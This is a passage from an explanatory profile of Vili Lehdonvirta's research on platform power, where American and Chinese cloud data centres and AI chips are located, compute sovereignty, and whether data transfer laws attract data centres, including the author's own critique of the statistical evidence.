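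Other doubts concern how far the historical comparison holds. A review in *Information, Communication & Society*, which the Oxford Internet Institute quotes on Lehdonvirta's profile, used the word "bold" for the hypothesis that platforms organise virtual space along a path similar to that of Western societies. Muldoon added that the book treats the state mostly as something that makes trade possible. It gives less attention to platforms' power over free speech, elections and surveillance, where better terms for merchants wouldn't help much.

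Muldoon also noted that platforms have no monopoly on violence, which many people regard as the defining feature of a state. The main difference Lehdonvirta himself stresses is that a state rules a territory, while a platform rules its users. But force matters too, because a platform can't imprison anyone, and its harshest punishment is usually to shut users out. How much that hurts depends on what they have built up there. The gold sellers Lehdonvirta studied in 2011 treated closed accounts as a normal business cost and opened new ones. An online merchant with ten years of good reviews would lose them by starting again with a new account.

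## How did he turn to AI compute, and what has he found?

After *Cloud Empires*, Lehdonvirta turned from the companies that run platforms to the data centres that host them. He told Aalto University that people had mostly debated digital policy at the level of applications and marketplaces, and that he wanted to extend the debate to data centres, servers and cables. He thinks the internet, which many still picture as countless small paths with no centre, has been through something like the industrial revolution, with huge data centres as its factories. Every data centre is in some country, so he is interested in who has jurisdiction over the computation. He told TIME that the research set out to find "Where is AI?"

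This was partly a return to the subject of his 2004 paper on cross-border data traffic.

He did most of the early mapping with Boxi Wu and Zoe Jay Hawkins. Wu, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studies the politics and environmental effects of AI infrastructure. Hawkins co-founded the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian think tank. Otto Kässi, who had built the Online Labour Index with him, joined later. The group is based at the Digital Economic Security Lab. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL)*, the lab's flagship project is GEOCLOUD, which tracks how far American and Chinese clouds reach into other countries and particular sectors.

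### American or Chinese?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the idea of weaponised interdependence, in which a state uses the network hubs under its authority to spy on other countries or cut them off. Their examples include the United States spying at the landing points of undersea cables and using the payment messaging network SWIFT to shut Iran out of global finance.

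Clouds could serve the same purposes. The US Cloud Act of 2018 can give American authorities access to data that American companies hold abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar effect. A cut-off could also do a lot of damage. An accidental outage at one Amazon data centre in Virginia froze banking apps, halted warehouses and stopped Roomba vacuum cleaners.

So it matters whose clouds a country hosts. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, compared three explanations:

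- Trade. Cloud companies build where they have customers, so a country that imports more from the United States should host more American data centres.
- Great-power rivalry. Washington and Beijing push their own clouds and try to keep the other's out. A power might do this alongside military pressure, so countries in conflict with it could host more of its data centres.
- The host country's choice. Governments steer towards the clouds of friendly powers, so countries in conflict with a power should host fewer of its data centres.

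They counted the "availability zones" of the three largest American and three largest Chinese providers in October 2023. A zone is roughly one to three large, connected data centres. Of 526 zones, 73 were in the United States and 137 in mainland China. The other 316 were in 37 countries (Hong Kong counted as one), and American companies owned 219 of those zones.

They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds that a zone is American vary with the country's trade, its security ties and its militarised disputes with either power since 1990. Countries that imported relatively more from the United States had more American zones, as did American allies. Countries that had been in a dispute with a power had fewer of its zones. Exports made no clear difference. By one common measure, trade alone accounted for about 23% of the variation, and trade and security together for 49%.

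Conflict has a fairly large effect. In a typical country, 64% of the zones are American. The model implies that a past dispute with the United States would lower this to about 44%, other things being equal. Taiwan, whose conflict is with China, imports far more from China than from the United States but hosts only American clouds.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues concluded that trade and host countries' choices explain the pattern better than great-power rivalry does. A country can hardly avoid global networks, but when there are two suppliers it can at least choose between them.

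I don't think the evidence separates the last two explanations as well as this suggests.

 

The United States has pressed other countries to reject Chinese clouds, and countries that have clashed with China are probably the easiest to persuade. If so, American pressure would produce the same pattern as free choice. Rivalry explains the Philippines better than choice does, because the Chinese government sponsored an Alibaba data centre in Manila while Chinese and Filipino ships were clashing at sea.

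The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The preferred model treats each zone as a separate decision, but providers open zones in clusters, and all 526 belonged to 187 cloud regions. When the researchers allowed for country-specific differences, the estimates kept the same direction but none was statistically significant. It would be hard to get much stronger evidence from data on only 37 countries at a single point in time.

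### North, South and Desert

Under compute governance, a regulator could, for example, require a developer's algorithms and data to pass an audit before a data centre starts training a model. Chips are easier to find and count than algorithms, and even a small state can enforce rules on its own territory if it has chips there.

To find out which states do, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, went back to the October 2023 census. They checked which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each of the 187 cloud regions, and sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

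| Group | Best chips on offer | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023), suited to training models | 15 countries, besides the US and China | Japan, India, Netherlands |
| Compute South | V100 (2017), better suited to running finished models | 13 countries | Brazil, South Africa, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All other countries | Kenya, Finland, United Arab Emirates |

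China had 27 regions with such chips, the United States 22 and the rest of the world 52. The American regions had more advanced chips. Eight of them offered the H100, and the only other region that did was in the Netherlands.

American export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why most other countries had none. To find out, the researchers interviewed ten experts from cloud companies, research and policy. One explanation was that new chips may reach the American market first. Another was that training doesn't need to happen near the developer, so a provider can put its best chips in a few big sites and let customers send their jobs there. A voice assistant, by contrast, works badly if the computer is too far from the user, which would explain why older chips were spread more evenly.

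This causes a problem for compute governance that the three groups don't capture. If training jobs are easy to move, a developer who dislikes Dutch audits can train in Virginia instead. Hosting good chips gives a government leverage only if developers have a reason to stay, such as a law that keeps their data in the country. A government in the Compute South may have more leverage over services that need to run near its citizens.

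A count of regions also doesn't measure capacity, because a region with a handful of chips counts as much as one with thousands. The cloud companies keep the quantities secret, and none of the ten experts could or would give figures. The experts agreed, however, that American regions probably had more chips of any given type, in which case the real gap is wider than the map shows. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also left out Google's own AI chips, for practical reasons.

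The census covers only public clouds, which anyone can rent, and so misses private and government clusters. Meta alone said it was investing in 340,000 Nvidia chips. Finland falls in the Compute Desert because its one cloud region had no AI chips, yet the town of Kajaani hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 graphics processors. The groups therefore reflect what an ordinary customer could rent in a country rather than all the compute located there.

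The OECD nevertheless built on the approach in the 2025 working paper by Lehdonvirta and colleagues. The OECD treats the 2023 census as the pilot and reports that 13 of its member countries had compute suited to training advanced models.

### Whose compute is it?

Other researchers have objected that location is not the same as legal control. American and Chinese laws apply to their companies abroad, so an American company's data centre in Warsaw may be subject to American as well as Polish law. The 2024 study mentioned this issue but left it for later work.

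*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examined compute sovereignty at three levels: territory, cloud provider and chip vendor. The researchers added three European providers (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud) to the original six, and the nine together had about 70% of the world market.

By the end of 2024 the nine ran 225 cloud regions, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries, and 24 of the countries had chips suited to training. The picture changes at each level:

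- Territory: The EU had 27 of the 132 regions, slightly more than the United States (26) or China (22).
- Provider: American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six, as a 2025 New York Times article in the NZ Herald reported.
- Chips: Only the United States and China had home-grown suppliers, and American companies supplied over 95% of the chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

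South Africa, for example, is the only African country with public cloud AI compute, so it has some sovereignty at the level of territory. It has none at the other two levels, because none of the nine providers or the chip vendors is South African. Its government can inspect the data centre, but it can't stop a foreign government from ordering the owner to hand over data or from blocking the next shipment of chips.

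Looking at the provider's nationality addresses much of the objection about legal control, but nationality is still a rough measure of that control. How far an American warrant reaches in practice depends on the contract, who holds the encryption keys and whether a local court objects. The census also leaves out small local providers, which may matter a good deal in their home markets.

The two censuses do not establish a trend. In 2023 Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had a region with AI chips, but the later study found such regions in only one of them, Brazil. Providers may have retired old chips, or the researchers may have counted differently. The censuses also go out of date quickly. S&P Global (2026) counted 15 new regions from six large providers in 2025, compared with eight in 2024.

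The lab's own data should make it easier to follow changes. The *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL) Data Repository* (Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues, 2026) has a year-by-year record of the nine providers' availability zones from 2006 to 2025, which anyone can use for free. It also has ratings of data transfer laws in more than 250 countries and territories, and evidence from freedom of information requests on which clouds public authorities use.

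### Do data laws attract data centres?

If the location of data centres matters, a government might try to influence it by making it harder to send personal data abroad. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) tested whether this works, using data centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024.

They had a language model read each country's privacy law and rate it from 0 (no rules on transfers) to 6 (every transfer needs approval). The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, scores 4. A human reviewer rated 20 of the laws independently and agreed with the model every time. The ratings were less stable when the researchers changed the model's instructions. Ratings from the two most different versions matched on whether a law reached level 4 in only 86% of cases.

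By 2024, 71 countries had a law at level 4 or above. Kässi and Lehdonvirta compared openings before and after each law with openings in countries that had no such law yet:

| Countries | Extra data centres a year | Change from before | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 | 21% | Not significant |
| Industries closer to consumers | 1.3 | 33% | Significant at 5% |
| Industries further from consumers | 0.1 | About none | Not significant |
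| Higher GDP | 1.0 | 22% | Significant at 10% |
| Lower GDP | 0.0 | None | Not significant |

The split by industry makes sense, because shops and apps handle more personal data than mines do.

Earlier research had found that the GDPR made companies use less computing. Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain how a country could still gain data centres. In their model, the law forces a share *ω* of all computing to stay at home. If computing costs *p*<sub>R</sub> abroad and *p*<sub>L</sub> at home, the average price is

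*p* = *p*<sub>R</sub> + (*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>)*ω*.

A stricter law raises *ω*. When computing costs more at home, this raises the average price and companies compute less, but they do more of it at home.

Suppose that a unit of computing costs 1 abroad and 1.2 at home, and that the law raises the home share from 20% to 50%. The average price rises from 1.04 to 1.10. If demand is inversely proportional to the square of the price, total computing drops by about 11%, while computing at home more than doubles. If home computing costs 5 instead, the average price rises from 1.8 to 3, total computing drops by 64%, and even computing at home falls by 10%. A strict law can therefore reduce computing at home where electricity or construction is expensive. Consistent with this, the researchers found larger increases in countries with cheaper electricity.

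In further checks, they found that openings hadn't risen before the laws and that neighbouring countries hadn't lost data centres. The laws also had no apparent effect on cryptocurrency mines, which handle no personal data. This counts against the idea that governments were simply trying to attract data centres of every kind. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that demand for cloud services was growing anyway, since miners mostly choose locations for cheap power.

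The result for consumer-facing economies is promising, but it was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.18) once the researchers corrected for having tested six groups of countries. It survived the correction when they capped extreme values. *Regulating the cloud*, a master's thesis that Lehdonvirta supervised and Kässi advised, found that stricter transfer rules alone did little to change where hyperscale providers build. Providers could often comply by changing contracts and organisation instead. Both results could be right if the new data centres mostly belong to smaller companies.

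Even where such a law works, it mainly affects the territorial level of sovereignty, because the new data centre may still belong to Amazon and run on Nvidia chips.

### His views on sovereignty and AI risk

Cloud companies have responded to Europe's worries by selling packages that keep data in the region, encrypt it and put local staff in charge. Lehdonvirta calls this "sovereignty-as-a-service". In an Aalto University article about GEOCLOUD, he asked whether sovereignty bought as a service is really sovereignty, and what would happen to the data if the company stopped providing the service. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* is somewhat more favourable. It finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase domestic control, but often rearrange dependence on foreign companies. That may be enough for a hospital that mainly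 wants to keep its records in the country, but it is much less reassuring to a government worried about sanctions.

European countries differ in how exposed they are. Lehdonvirta contrasts Britain, where large parts of government run on Amazon's cloud, with Germany, where public bodies mostly keep their own servers. Finland seems closer to Britain. UpCloud's *Who's Really in Control of Your Cloud Data?* (2026) cites Aalto research that found that 64% of Finnish authorities' digital services use infrastructure run by American companies. UpCloud took the figure from a press report and, as a Finnish cloud company, has an interest in it.

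Lehdonvirta has also written about the data centres that foreign companies want to build in Finland. In *Datakeskusinvestoinnit Suomeen*, an article for the Finnish journal *Poliittinen talous*, he uses international political economy to ask whether they are a good deal for the country. His three levels suggest why the answer isn't obvious. A new data centre brings computing under Finnish jurisdiction, but it also uses Finnish land and electricity, and its owner is still subject to another government.

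His best-known comparison is with oil. He told the New York Times that oil producers have had an outsized influence on world affairs and that "compute producers could have something similar". The comparison works well for a supply cut-off, which could be even more sudden than an oil embargo because nobody can stockpile rented computing. It works less well for geography, because oil deposits are fixed in place, while a company can build a data centre wherever it can get chips, power and permission. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre is more like one with a foreign-owned refinery than like Saudi Arabia. The counterparts of the oil producers are probably the United States and China, whose companies own the clouds and design the chips.

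Lehdonvirta doesn't seem to have taken a public position on catastrophic risk from AI. Many people who worry about such risks are interested in compute governance. *Compute North vs. Compute South* draws on Lennart Heim's research on the subject, and Heim commented on a draft. But Lehdonvirta himself asks which governments could enforce rules on AI, whatever the rules are for.
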